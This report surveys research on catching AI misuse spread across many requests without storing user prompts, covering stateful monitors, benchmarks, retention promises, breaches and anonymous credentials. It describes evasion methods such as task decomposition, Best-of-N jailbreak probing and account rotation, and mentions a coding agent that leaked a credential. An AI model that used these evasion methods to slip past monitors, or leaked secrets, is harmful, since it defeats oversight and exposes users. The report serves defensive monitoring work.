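# Detecting AI misuse spread across many requests without keeping raw user traffic

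## What is misuse spread across many requests, and why does privacy make it hard to catch?

Companies that run AI models watch for people who use them to do harm. The standard check is software that scores one request at a time (a single prompt and the model's response) and blocks or flags whatever looks dangerous. This check misses some misuse because no single request looks dangerous. A person or program can detect that misuse only by reading many requests together, which seems to require storing what users wrote. Many people and businesses will not accept this, and AI providers have promised some business customers not to do it.

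In an invented example, a small group wants to collect salaries from remote jobs under made-up identities. One member pastes a job advertisement into a chatbot and asks for a cover letter. Two days later, another asks how to answer an interviewer's question about a difficult colleague. Two weeks after that, a member asks for an invoice template for a contractor's first month of work. Honest job-seekers and freelancers make all of these requests every day, in much the same words. The fraud lies in five people requesting forty cover letters under eleven names, which no single letter shows.

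Real groups spread misuse across many requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a threat report by Nimmo and colleagues on people who submitted fraudulent job applications and used language models at each step of recruitment. Their requests formed a campaign, which is a set of requests that serve one harmful aim, whether they come from one account or many.

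### The main patterns

Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Brown and colleagues studied deliberate decomposition by an attacker who uses a strong model with safeguards and a weak, locally run model without them. The attacker breaks the forbidden task into small questions, puts each one to the strong model, and uses the weak model to combine the answers. They tested this on fifty multiple-choice biology questions, chosen because weak models mostly got them wrong and safety-trained models refused them. GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, answered about 1% of them correctly when asked outright. Decomposition raised that to 45%. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses, but GPT-5 also refused the small questions less often, answering 48% of them compared with about 1% of the originals.

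A person can also spread misuse across requests without any special technique. Before a vehicle bomb went off outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the bomber asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but did not ask outright how to build a bomb.

In repeated probing, an attacker sends one forbidden request again and again with small changes, hoping that some version gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "Best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker tries hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.) A monitor may well catch most of the attempts but miss the one that works, and the best warning of that one is the series of near-copies that came before it. A clumsy or curious user might send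 one refused prompt, but is very unlikely to send three hundred variations of it in an afternoon.

A campaign can also be spread over many accounts, so that each account does very little. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists coordination across accounts among the risks that single interactions do not reveal. Accounts are easy to get. Lenhard's *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (2026) describes a resale market where sellers use stolen keys and accounts they register in bulk to offer access to American models at a steep discount. A buyer uses an account that someone else opened and can switch to another the next day.

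Stolen credentials create the opposite problem. The account has a real owner, a payment record and plenty of honest traffic, and the thief's requests are mixed in with it. The security company Sekoia set up a decoy server for building AI agents and watched an intruder steal its credentials and try to misuse its agent. According to Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), thieves now harvest the logins around business AI services. Lenhard's fourteen decoy servers, which looked like model servers left open by mistake, drew 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. That total is better evidence of scanning than of misuse, since only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything. Sekoia, Sophos and Lenhard's company all sell security products, and none of these findings gives the share of accounts that thieves control, but they do show that requests from one account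 can come from more than one person.

### Why a better classifier does not solve it

A single-request monitor judges each request or conversation alone and keeps nothing afterwards. It scores the text and flags anything above a threshold. If a fraudster's cover letter could just as well have come from an honest applicant, both get the same score, so any threshold that flags one flags the other. Suppose 10,000 people ask for cover letters in a day and 20 of them are frauds. Flagging every cover letter catches the 20 but raises 9,980 false alarms, while flagging none misses all 20. The false positive rate, meaning the share of innocent users or requests that a monitor flags, is too high to accept in the first case and zero in the second. Training the classifier better would not help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the frauds from the honest applicants.

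Brown and colleagues mapped how a small language model, Llama-3-8B, represents different prompts internally. Jailbreak prompts fell near the harmful questions that models refuse. Decomposed prompts, which each ask for one piece of a harmful task, fell mostly among harmless questions, and they looked more harmless as the attacker cut the task into more pieces. GPT-5 still declined about half of these prompts, so checks on single requests do stop some careless attackers, though they are weakest against patient ones.

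### What any remedy needs

The alternative is a monitor with memory, which combines information from separate requests, sessions or accounts. Researchers usually call such monitors "stateful", and Brown and colleagues consider them promising. All of them depend on linkage, memory and a rule about disclosure.

Linkage is knowing, or inferring, that separate requests come from the same person or group. Brown and colleagues assume a stable account or identifier, which is enough for decomposition or probing by one customer, but they acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts to escape it. When a campaign uses many accounts, the provider has to infer the connection from other signs, such as shared payment details, network addresses or suspiciously similar text. When credentials are stolen, the account joins the thief's requests to the owner's, and the monitor has to separate them. Linkage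 also creates a privacy problem, because a table showing which requests belong to which person is sensitive even if it contains none of their words.

Memory means that something from Monday's cover letter must still exist when the invoice request arrives two weeks later. That could be the letter itself or a derived record, which is anything that software computes from a request and keeps after deleting the text, such as a hash (a short fingerprint of the text), a score, a label, or a summary. The retention period is how long the provider stores the text itself. The detection window is the period over which the monitor combines evidence, and it can be much longer because derived records can outlast the text. For example, a provider could delete every conversation after a day and keep a one-line label for a year.

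Someone has to act on what the monitor finds, so there must be a rule for what it discloses and to whom. An alert might go to the provider's staff, the customer whose account it concerns, or the police, and it might include only a category or the whole conversation. Companies already handle this differently. Anthropic lets a small group of approved reviewers open flagged conversations from the models its 2026 policy covers, while OpenAI has designed a system that would show its staff only the type and severity of an alert. Staff who see only a category cannot easily tell a fraud ring from a careers adviser who writes forty cover letters a week, but letting them read whole conversations gives them access that customers wanted to prevent.

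### Whom privacy protects against

The provider's employees may read stored text, intruders may steal it, and courts and governments may demand it. The provider may also later use it in ways users didn't foresee, such as training a model or testing software. A safeguard against one of these risks can be useless against another. For example, an access log may deter a nosy employee but offers no protection against a court order.

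The clearest example of a court making a company keep user data is the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all of ChatGPT's output logs. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI responded by citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. On May 13, after OpenAI had made no commitment to set the data aside, Wang ordered it to keep all output log data that it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law required the deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). A district judge let the order stand in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible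 inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright.

The order overrode OpenAI's normal practice of removing deleted chats and API content within 30 days. (An API is the interface through which other companies' software calls a model.) According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers. It did not cover API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise to some business customers not to keep prompts and responses after processing. OpenAI had never stored these customers' text, so it had nothing to preserve. The duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation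 Order* (2025). Logs that OpenAI had already set aside stayed in storage, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

Courts can also order a provider to hand over ordinary stored chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes an order for a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, a period that ended months before the preservation order. OpenAI said it would comply for the time being while it appealed. A spokesperson for the Times, quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, replied that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI would anonymize the chats and a protective order covered them. Those protections are real, but the court and the parties worked them out afterwards, and the people who wrote the chats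 had no say in them. A court order can override a 30-day deletion rule, but it can't produce text that the provider never stored.

The best evidence on intruders comes from Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (HD Moore, 2026) reports what happened when the company's researchers sent about two million prompts containing planted secrets to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt carried unique web links and login credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have read that prompt.

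Attackers had access to three companies that run models for others, in the earliest case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that in the largest breach, the thief took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. Some were requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the thief copied traffic as it arrived and that not storing text may not prevent such theft. Some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention (ZDR) flag. The thief then used access keys that Dragos had planted in the requests as bait to try to create new keys for Amazon's AI service, which shows how stolen prompts can lead directly to misuse inside someone else's account. The three companies were also processing genuine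 requests, and *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) relays Dragos's view that the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

The study also found people and systems keeping or opening text without any break-in. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted the secret link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had a saved copy of the full prompt. An unnamed Chinese AI lab fetched links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection".

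OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many such companies, responded by dropping three of them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that it also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (each one provider's entry point to one model), some only as a precaution. The study does not show how common such breaches are. It probably undercounts the people who read prompts, because it could not detect anyone who read one and left the bait alone.

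The Chinese-language summary *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports the explanation that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, then gave on November 24. MiniMax said a security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including ones that OpenRouter had marked ZDR, saved the addresses in a security log and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax switched the system off on the affected routes, deleted the saved addresses and said it had found no other disclosure of prompts or responses to third parties. The system was meant to catch abuse, but it had kept records derived from the requests of customers who expected nothing to be kept, and a private link can be the most sensitive part of a prompt.

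A later change of use can be as mundane as software testing. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that Together AI, another company that runs models, had saved samples of customers' prompts in June and July 2026 to test software. One of its AI coding agents later published a credential that gave access to the private store, and an outsider downloaded the samples. Deleting the text after processing would have prevented this leak, but it would not have stopped the October thief, who took requests as they arrived. NEAR AI likewise acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder could have watched requests while its server processed them.

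### Four meanings of not retaining traffic

Raw traffic is the full text of prompts and responses, as opposed to anything computed from it. A promise of zero data retention (ZDR) for this text can mean different things. In 2025 OpenAI told ZDR customers that it never logged their inputs and outputs. Its 2026 proposal uses the same term for a system that stores the text on infrastructure the customer controls. Even when it promises not to log inputs and outputs, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting.

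| Meaning | What survives processing | What a monitor can combine later | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing kept | Neither text nor records | Nothing | Text in transit and during processing |
| Only derived records kept | Hashes, scores, labels or summaries | Whatever the records preserve | The records, which may reveal more than their designers intended |
| Text kept by the customer | Full text on systems the customer controls | Full text, if the customer's systems supply it | Text on the customer's side, to intruders and courts there |
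| Text kept encrypted | Full text that the provider stores but cannot read | Full text, inside software that has the key | Text, to anyone who obtains the key or subverts that software |

Keeping nothing gives the strongest protection against court orders and new uses of the data, but when the invoice request arrives, no trace of the cover letter remains. Derived records preserve some information, but someone has to decide in advance what will matter. A label such as "cover letter" might be too vague to expose the fraud ring, while a label that includes the applicant's name would expose the ring and every honest applicant too. If the customer keeps the text, a monitor can go back to the original words, but a dishonest customer then controls the evidence. Encryption takes that control away from the customer only if someone else holds a key, and the user's privacy then depends on who that is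 and what software they can run with it.

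## How much do monitors with memory catch?

A monitor with memory that can read everything catches more campaigns than a single-request monitor, and catches them sooner, but it still misses many and refuses some honest users. In the most detailed test so far, a monitor with memory caught 66% of simulated campaigns, while a single-request monitor that refused the same share of harmless conversations caught 55%. Methods that protect privacy have less information, so results like these are the standard for judging them.

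### Grouping requests by meaning

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that searches for campaigns across all of a provider's accounts while requests are still arriving. They had in mind a 2025 operation against thirty targets, in which attackers gave Anthropic's coding agent small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation later by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, and the researchers wanted software that could do this before an attack succeeded.

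Their monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores them for suspiciousness from 0 to 1. A single-request monitor would stop here.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
3. Software compares this embedding with the average embedding of each existing cluster of requests. If the closest cluster is similar enough, the request joins it and shifts its average slightly. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
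4. The software adds the text, its score and its session identifier to the cluster's list, skipping duplicates.
5. If the request or its cluster looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the request next to the most suspicious earlier texts in the cluster and decides whether to allow it.

A request can trigger the fifth step if its own score is high, but not high enough for an outright refusal, or if its cluster has built up enough evidence. The cluster meets that condition when its *k* highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and at least *k* earlier texts each scored above a minimum. With invented numbers, five texts that each score 0.45 add up to 2.25, which would pass a threshold of 2 even though none would be alarming alone. For the final reading, the model is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse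 a request merely because it mentions software vulnerabilities or hacking contests.

Clustering reduces the computation needed for each new request. With a million stored conversations, comparing a new request with every earlier one would take a million comparisons, and regrouping them all each time would take far more. If those conversations fall into 5,000 clusters, each new request needs only 5,000 comparisons. The compute-intensive final reading happened rarely, so about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

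This monitor connects requests by subject, so it can link requests from different accounts without knowing who owns the accounts. It still depends heavily on raw traffic, because in the final step a model reads extracts from several people's conversations side by side. Without those extracts, the model would have only scores and a rough topic. Storing only the embeddings would not solve the privacy problem either, since software can sometimes recover text from them.

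### What memory added

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues simulated campaigns based on hacking exercises. A weaker model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, held the overall goal and gave pieces of the work to agents running the stronger GPT-5.2, each in a fresh conversation. The weaker model solved none of ten hard exercises alone, but 37% to 40% of them with this help. The researchers then scattered 50 such campaigns among harmless conversations from coding and web-browsing agents, and repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

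| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Single-request | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With memory, cautious setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-request, cautious setting | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory, sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Single-request, sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

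Memory raised the catch rate by about 11 percentage points at the cautious setting and halved the false positive rate at the sensitive setting. The single-request monitor did better than one might expect for misuse that is supposedly visible only across many requests, partly because each campaign contains many requests and the monitor needs only one careless request to catch it.

The monitor with memory also detected campaigns sooner. At its sensitive setting, Brown and colleagues report a delay of 25.4 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37.2 for a single-request monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. A missed campaign counts at its full length, so some of this improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than from detecting the same ones earlier. The paper also calls the measure "TTD99" in its text and "TTD90" in a figure, and explains neither number. It is therefore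 safer to use these results to compare the monitors than to estimate a typical delay. But if an attacker can take 25 harmful steps before detection, much of the damage may already be done, and there are mathematical limits on how quickly any monitor can gather enough evidence.

More background traffic made detection harder. Real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, so most alerts would be false alarms. Suppose a provider handles a million harmless conversations and ten campaigns in a day, and the cautious setting works as well as it did in the test. It would catch six or seven campaigns and refuse 14,700 harmless conversations, or about 2,200 for every campaign caught. A provider could not refuse that many people. It could instead use the alerts to decide what to examine more closely, but it would need people or another system to do that review.

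Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, making more than 100,000 attempts. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak reuse versions of it across sessions. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Extra text within the same conversation helped at first but soon stopped, which suggests that the useful information came from connecting sessions.

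In the same exercise, early versions of the monitor kept ambiguous texts in a cluster's memory too long, which caused many false positives. The researchers then removed duplicates and showed the final model only the most suspicious texts. Longer storage can therefore make a monitor less accurate as well as more intrusive, unless the system selects which texts to keep.

### Remembering one user or one conversation

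A simpler design keeps a separate memory for each user. Brown and colleagues tested one in 2025 on decomposed biology questions, as part of their Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. Only about 1% of the questions they generated passed their filters for difficulty and refusal. Each simulated user had a history of 10 to 400 prompts, from which the monitor kept up to thirty that a classifier had scored as most harmful. A language model then read those prompts together and labelled the user harmful or benign. Because the monitor selects prompts by suspicion rather than date, an important early prompt can stay in memory however much the user sends later.

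Each monitor's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a small safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on single decomposed prompts and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of these attacks raised its scores to 0.76 and 0.89. Adding a memory of the user's most suspicious prompts raised the trained classifier's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the score of Llama-3-70B, a larger model that can reason about many texts at once, from 0.71 to 0.86.

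As harmful prompts became a smaller share of a user's history, every classifier raised more false alarms for each attacker it found. The harmless prompts in this test were also pieces of biology questions, which made them harder to tell from the harmful ones than most real traffic would be.

Memory also helps within a single conversation, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), which assembled about 6,200 simulated conversations between a user, an AI agent and its tools. At a false positive rate of up to 10%, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message flagged 78% of decomposition attacks, while monitors that also saw everything before it flagged 94% to 96%. These tests did not connect separate accounts, so they cover the easy case in which one transcript contains the whole campaign.

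The researchers also checked whether the first flag came at the right time. For each attack they marked a window that runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the goal. In decomposition attacks the median window was ten messages long, and even the best monitor's first flag fell within the window only half the time. Most of the other flags came too early. Many of these fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, though a provider might still welcome the warning. In one of the 21 cases the researchers inspected, nothing harmful had happened. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as on time raised the timing scores by 14 to 27 percentage points, so many of the early flags were only slightly early.

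Timing was much better for prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction arrives inside an email or web page that the agent reads. One monitor's first flag fell inside the window in 95% of those attacks. The harm in a prompt injection arrives in one place, whereas in decomposition it builds up gradually, so even careful readers may disagree about where it starts. When two AI models marked the starting point in 40 conversations, they chose exactly the same message 67.5% of the time.

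The monitors also often raised an alarm when nothing bad followed. Most of them flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the user asked for something harmful. Some providers may want to know about such attempts, but an alert then means only that a user asked for something harmful, not that they got it.

### Linking the traces of real campaigns

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) is built from 24 real campaigns in public reports by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. They include ransomware, phishing and North Korean job fraud much like the invented cover-letter example. Investigators directly observed attackers using a language model in 13 of the campaigns, but its role in six remains unconfirmed. The researchers had a model split each campaign into 4 to 16 tasks, then had agents carry out the tasks in an isolated environment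 to check that together they produced the attack. They selected tasks that a single-request monitor would accept, so by design such a monitor does little better than chance on this data.

Their detector draws a graph in which each point is one use of a tool, such as reading a file or opening a web page. Lines join uses that happened in the same session, came one after another, mentioned the same file, web address or machine, or had similar contents. It then estimates how likely each point is to belong to an attack. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines the share of attack events the detector found with the share of its flags that were right. The best of seven detectors scored 0.956 and the worst 0.878.

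Scores for individual campaigns were much lower. The best detector scored 0.81 on an espionage campaign that left many traces, and 0.06 on Operation Dream Job, which left very few. Nearly every event in that test was harmless and the detector judged 94.7% of events correctly, so it must have wrongly flagged about one harmless event in twenty, enough for false alarms to far outnumber the traces of a small campaign.

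The high overall scores may also partly reflect how the researchers made the data. The attack records came from agents that actually ran the tasks, but a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made up the harmless ones. A detector could therefore score well by learning to tell real records from invented ones. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets may differ in ways they did not measure. In an early version, the difference in length made them trivial to tell apart.

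This detector comes closest to working without conversations because it relies on records of what the agent did, though those records still include file names and web addresses.

### Reading a selection instead of everything

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) found that, on a benchmark called CSTM-Bench, a monitor did better when it read a limited selection of past messages than when it read all of them. The benchmark has 26 attack scenarios, one for each type of attack, and 28 harmless ones. In each scenario, an AI agent works under a written policy across a few dozen sessions. In a typical attack, about four messages carry the harmful parts. Half of the harmless scenarios are structured like an attack, for instance with a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request.

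Azarafrooz tested three ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for attacks: reading each session alone, reading all the messages in order, or reading a list of at most 50 entries that a ranking program had picked as the most informative. The tests used both the original attacks and a reworded version in which individual sessions looked more innocent.

| What the model read | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | Plain harmless scenarios flagged (of 14) | Attack-like harmless scenarios flagged (of 14) |
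|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Every message | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| A selection of up to 50 entries | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The model probably missed attacks because a few suspicious messages among many ordinary ones looked like minor oddities in a normal working month. The longest history filled less than 15% of the text the model could take in at once, so lack of room was not the cause. In six of the reworded attacks, the model detected a problem when given one session alone but not when given that session along with everything else. Removing most of the ordinary material made the pattern easier to detect and reduced false alarms.

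This is encouraging for privacy, since a provider that keeps less text may detect just as much misuse, or even more. But software still has to read every message to choose what to keep, and the entries it keeps are likely to be the ones a user would least want anyone to see. It also has to choose before anyone knows what the campaign is. Selection missed one attack that the model caught when it read the full history, because the attacker's changes of identity no longer stood out enough to be kept.

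The experiment is also small. The difference between 23 and 25 original attacks is two scenarios, and Azarafrooz cautions that the results show only a direction. The model received different instructions along with the selection, which may explain part of the gain. The attack scenarios contained only 22 to 40 messages each, fewer than the 50 entries the list can hold, so the experiment did not test discarding most of a long history. It is still unknown whether 50 entries would be enough for a customer who sends thousands of requests a year.

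### How far to trust simulated traffic

All five tests used artificial campaigns, and in most of them a single model or program wrote the whole attack. The parts of such an attack may resemble each other in ways that a real criminal group's work would not, making them easier to connect. Brown and colleagues note that their monitor helps only when the parts of an attack leave enough related evidence to form a cluster. A group whose members each use a model for a different job, such as cover letters, invoices and interview practice, may not leave such evidence.

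The coding tasks used as harmless traffic also poorly represent the work most likely to cause false alarms, which is honest work that resembles misuse, such as security testing, toxicology and fraud investigation. Brown and colleagues treated hacking exercises as forbidden so that they had something to detect, and they acknowledge in their instructions to the monitor that this policy can block legitimate defensive work. A false positive rate of 1.47% on coding agents is therefore a poor guide to the rate among security professionals.

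None of the tests follows real users for weeks or months. The test campaigns put requests in order but include little information about the time between them. In real use, people change jobs, take up new interests, share accounts with colleagues and leave gaps of a month between related requests. A monitor that remembers the last thousand requests will behave very differently on a busy account than on a quiet one.

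Some of these problems may make the results too pessimistic. Brown and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, for both the first scores and the final reading. A stronger model might judge the evidence better. Their monitor also did not use payment records, account age or the other information a provider has about its customers.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable than the absolute numbers, since both monitors face the same artificial data. Memory improved detection in the clustering, per-user and single-conversation tests. In CSTM-Bench, a monitor that read everything raised fewer false alarms than one that read one session at a time, but it caught slightly fewer attacks. The evidence therefore supports carefully designed memory, but gives no reason to think that simply storing more will help.

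### Knowing which accounts belong together

A per-user memory works only if the provider can link requests to the same user. Clustering requests by meaning partly avoids this need, but it also groups honest people working on the same problem. Providers have other signals for linking requests, each of which produces different errors and reveals different information about the customer.

| Signal | What it can connect | Whom it may connect wrongly | What the provider learns |
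|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Requests under one login | An owner and a thief, or colleagues who share a login | The customer's whole history of use |
| Payment | Accounts that use the same card or bank account | Employees with a company card | Usually a legal name and billing address |
| Device | Accounts used on the same phone or browser | Members of a household | An identifier that can follow someone from one account to another |
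| Network address | Accounts that connect from the same place | Strangers in one office or on one mobile network | Approximate location and internet company |
| Content | Requests on similar subjects | People with the same job or problem | What the customer is working on |

Combining signals reduces the mistakes. Five accounts sharing an office network are unremarkable, but they are worth investigating if they also opened on the same day and paid with cards in sequence. Investigators already use patterns like this to find coordinated accounts on social networks. A provider can use most of these signals without keeping any prompts or responses, so a ZDR promise that covers only text would still allow them.

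Brown and colleagues argue that linking accounts is useful even when it is imperfect. Every extra account takes an attacker some effort, and perhaps another payment method or identity check, and moving between accounts can itself look unusual. They point to the espionage case, where Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved. The argument is weaker where attackers can cheaply buy stolen accounts that have already passed the checks.

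Identity checks raise that cost. Banks must verify who their customers are, and Brown and colleagues suggest that AI providers could build on those checks to establish who is behind an account. An outside company could inspect a passport and tell the provider only that this person has not already opened an account, though the outside company would then know who uses the service. Identity checks don't prevent the use of stolen logins, because they establish only who opened the account. They also shut out people who lack suitable documents or have good reason not to show them, such as dissidents and journalists' sources.

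Sun, Zhao and colleagues found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that when a provider can't tell which identities belong to the same attacker, no monitor that uses only requests and account records can reliably stop decomposition without blocking many honest users.

### Limiting use without learning names

Anonymous credentials can limit each person's activity without recording who that person is. The best-known system, Privacy Pass, was first designed to spare people who browse anonymously from repeatedly solving "prove you are human" puzzles. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as a standard in 2024.

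Suppose a provider allows each verified customer 100 requests a day. Each morning the customer's software collects 100 digital tokens, and it spends one with each request. The provider must be able to recognise its own tokens without being able to tell which customer received which. A blind signature makes this possible, and one version works as follows:

1. The customer's software picks a random number *t* to serve as the token, and a second random number *r* to disguise it.
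2. It computes a hash of the token, *H(t)*, and sends the provider *H(t)* × *r*^*e* (mod *N*), where *e* and *N* are the provider's public key.
3. The provider checks that the customer has tokens left for the day and signs the disguised number by raising it to its secret power *d*. The keys fit together so that the result equals *H(t)*^*d* × *r* (mod *N*).
4. The software divides by *r*, which leaves *H(t)*^*d*, a valid signature on a token that the provider has never seen.
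5. Later, the software sends *t* and the signature with a request. The provider checks the signature with its public key and makes sure that nobody has spent *t* before.

The provider knows that a particular customer collected 100 tokens, but when it receives one, it learns only that some verified customer is making a request. It can't match the two events using the tokens alone, even if it keeps complete records of both. Other information might still link them. A customer is easy to recognise if they collect tokens and use one a second later from the same network address, or if they sign a cover letter with their real name.

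Newer designs spare customers from collecting tokens one at a time. In Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, a customer receives a single credential that works a fixed number of times in each period. Each use produces a tag computed from a counter and a secret inside the credential, along with a proof that the counter is within the limit. Tags from different counter values look unrelated, but reusing a value produces the same tag, which the provider can refuse. Anonymous Credit Tokens work like a prepaid card. The customer spends part of a hidden balance and gets back a fresh token for the rest, which suits AI services because a long request costs much more to run than a short one. Both designs let the provider enforce the limit without learning which uses came from the same customer.

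This kind of limit works well against misuse that needs volume. At 100 requests a day, someone who wants to try 300 versions of a forbidden prompt would need three days, or three verified identities to finish in one. The limit does little against the fraud ring, whose forty cover letters in a few weeks fall far below any limit that honest customers would tolerate. It also depends on the initial identity check, since a person who can pass it ten times gets ten allowances.

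Full anonymity also removes the links between requests that a per-user memory needs. If every request arrives with an unrelated token, the provider has no session or account identifiers. It could still cluster the requests by meaning, but it couldn't tell whether one person asked thirty suspicious questions or thirty people asked one each.

A compromise is to let each credential produce a pseudonym that stays the same for one provider and one period, such as a month. The provider can then tell which requests belong together, and remember the most suspicious of them, without knowing whose they are. When the month ends, the pseudonym changes and the provider can't link new requests to earlier ones. This reveals more than a simple rate limit does, because a month of someone's questions may be enough to identify them. It also prevents the monitor from following anyone for longer than one period.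 If the fraud ring asks for cover letters in late March and an invoice template in early April, a monitor that relies on monthly pseudonyms will treat the requests as coming from two different customers.

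## How long must the detection window be?

Monitoring that relies on monthly pseudonyms, or solely on text that the provider deletes after 30 days, works only if misuse usually becomes visible within a month. Published cases range from break-ins that took a few hours to a group that returned within a year of its exposure, so no single period suits them all. The time a monitor needs depends mainly on how many requests it can tie to one person or group and how much each request reveals.

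### How long known campaigns ran

The best-known case is the espionage operation against about thirty targets, described earlier. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected it in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, but not when the attack began, so nobody outside the company knows how long it lasted. At its peak, the operation sent several requests a second.

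Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more durations, from cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One criminal group used a stolen access key for about three weeks. A hacktivist who attacked European political parties worked for a month using only stolen keys. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, Anthropic's model, over several weeks. But in one break-in, the intruders went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

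The largest request counts come from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The technique is common and legitimate, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI developers of using fraudulent accounts to do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million requests to three of them, and the company's September report covers later campaigns. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) summarises a letter to US senators that gives exact dates for part of Alibaba's alleged campaign.

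| Campaign | Period counted | Requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, reported February 2026 | Not published | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Unknown (about 670 per account in all) |
| Xiaomi, March–April 2026 | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, April 22–June 5, 2026 | 45 days | Nearly 29 million | About 25,000 | About 26 |
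| Moonshot, one episode in 2026 | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| DeepSeek, July 2026 | 14 days | Over 12.1 million | Not published | Unknown |
| Zhipu, June–July 2026 | 17 days | Over 3.4 million | Not published | Unknown |

The averages in the last column matter most for a monitor that watches each account separately. Moonshot's campaign used 5,380 accounts, which each sent about six requests a day on average, fewer than many office workers send. A monitor that treated them as one customer would have had plenty of evidence within minutes.

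A very short window is enough to detect some campaigns. SecurityBrief UK describes one in which Google found more than 100,000 prompts intended to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. Google says its systems recognised the activity in real time.

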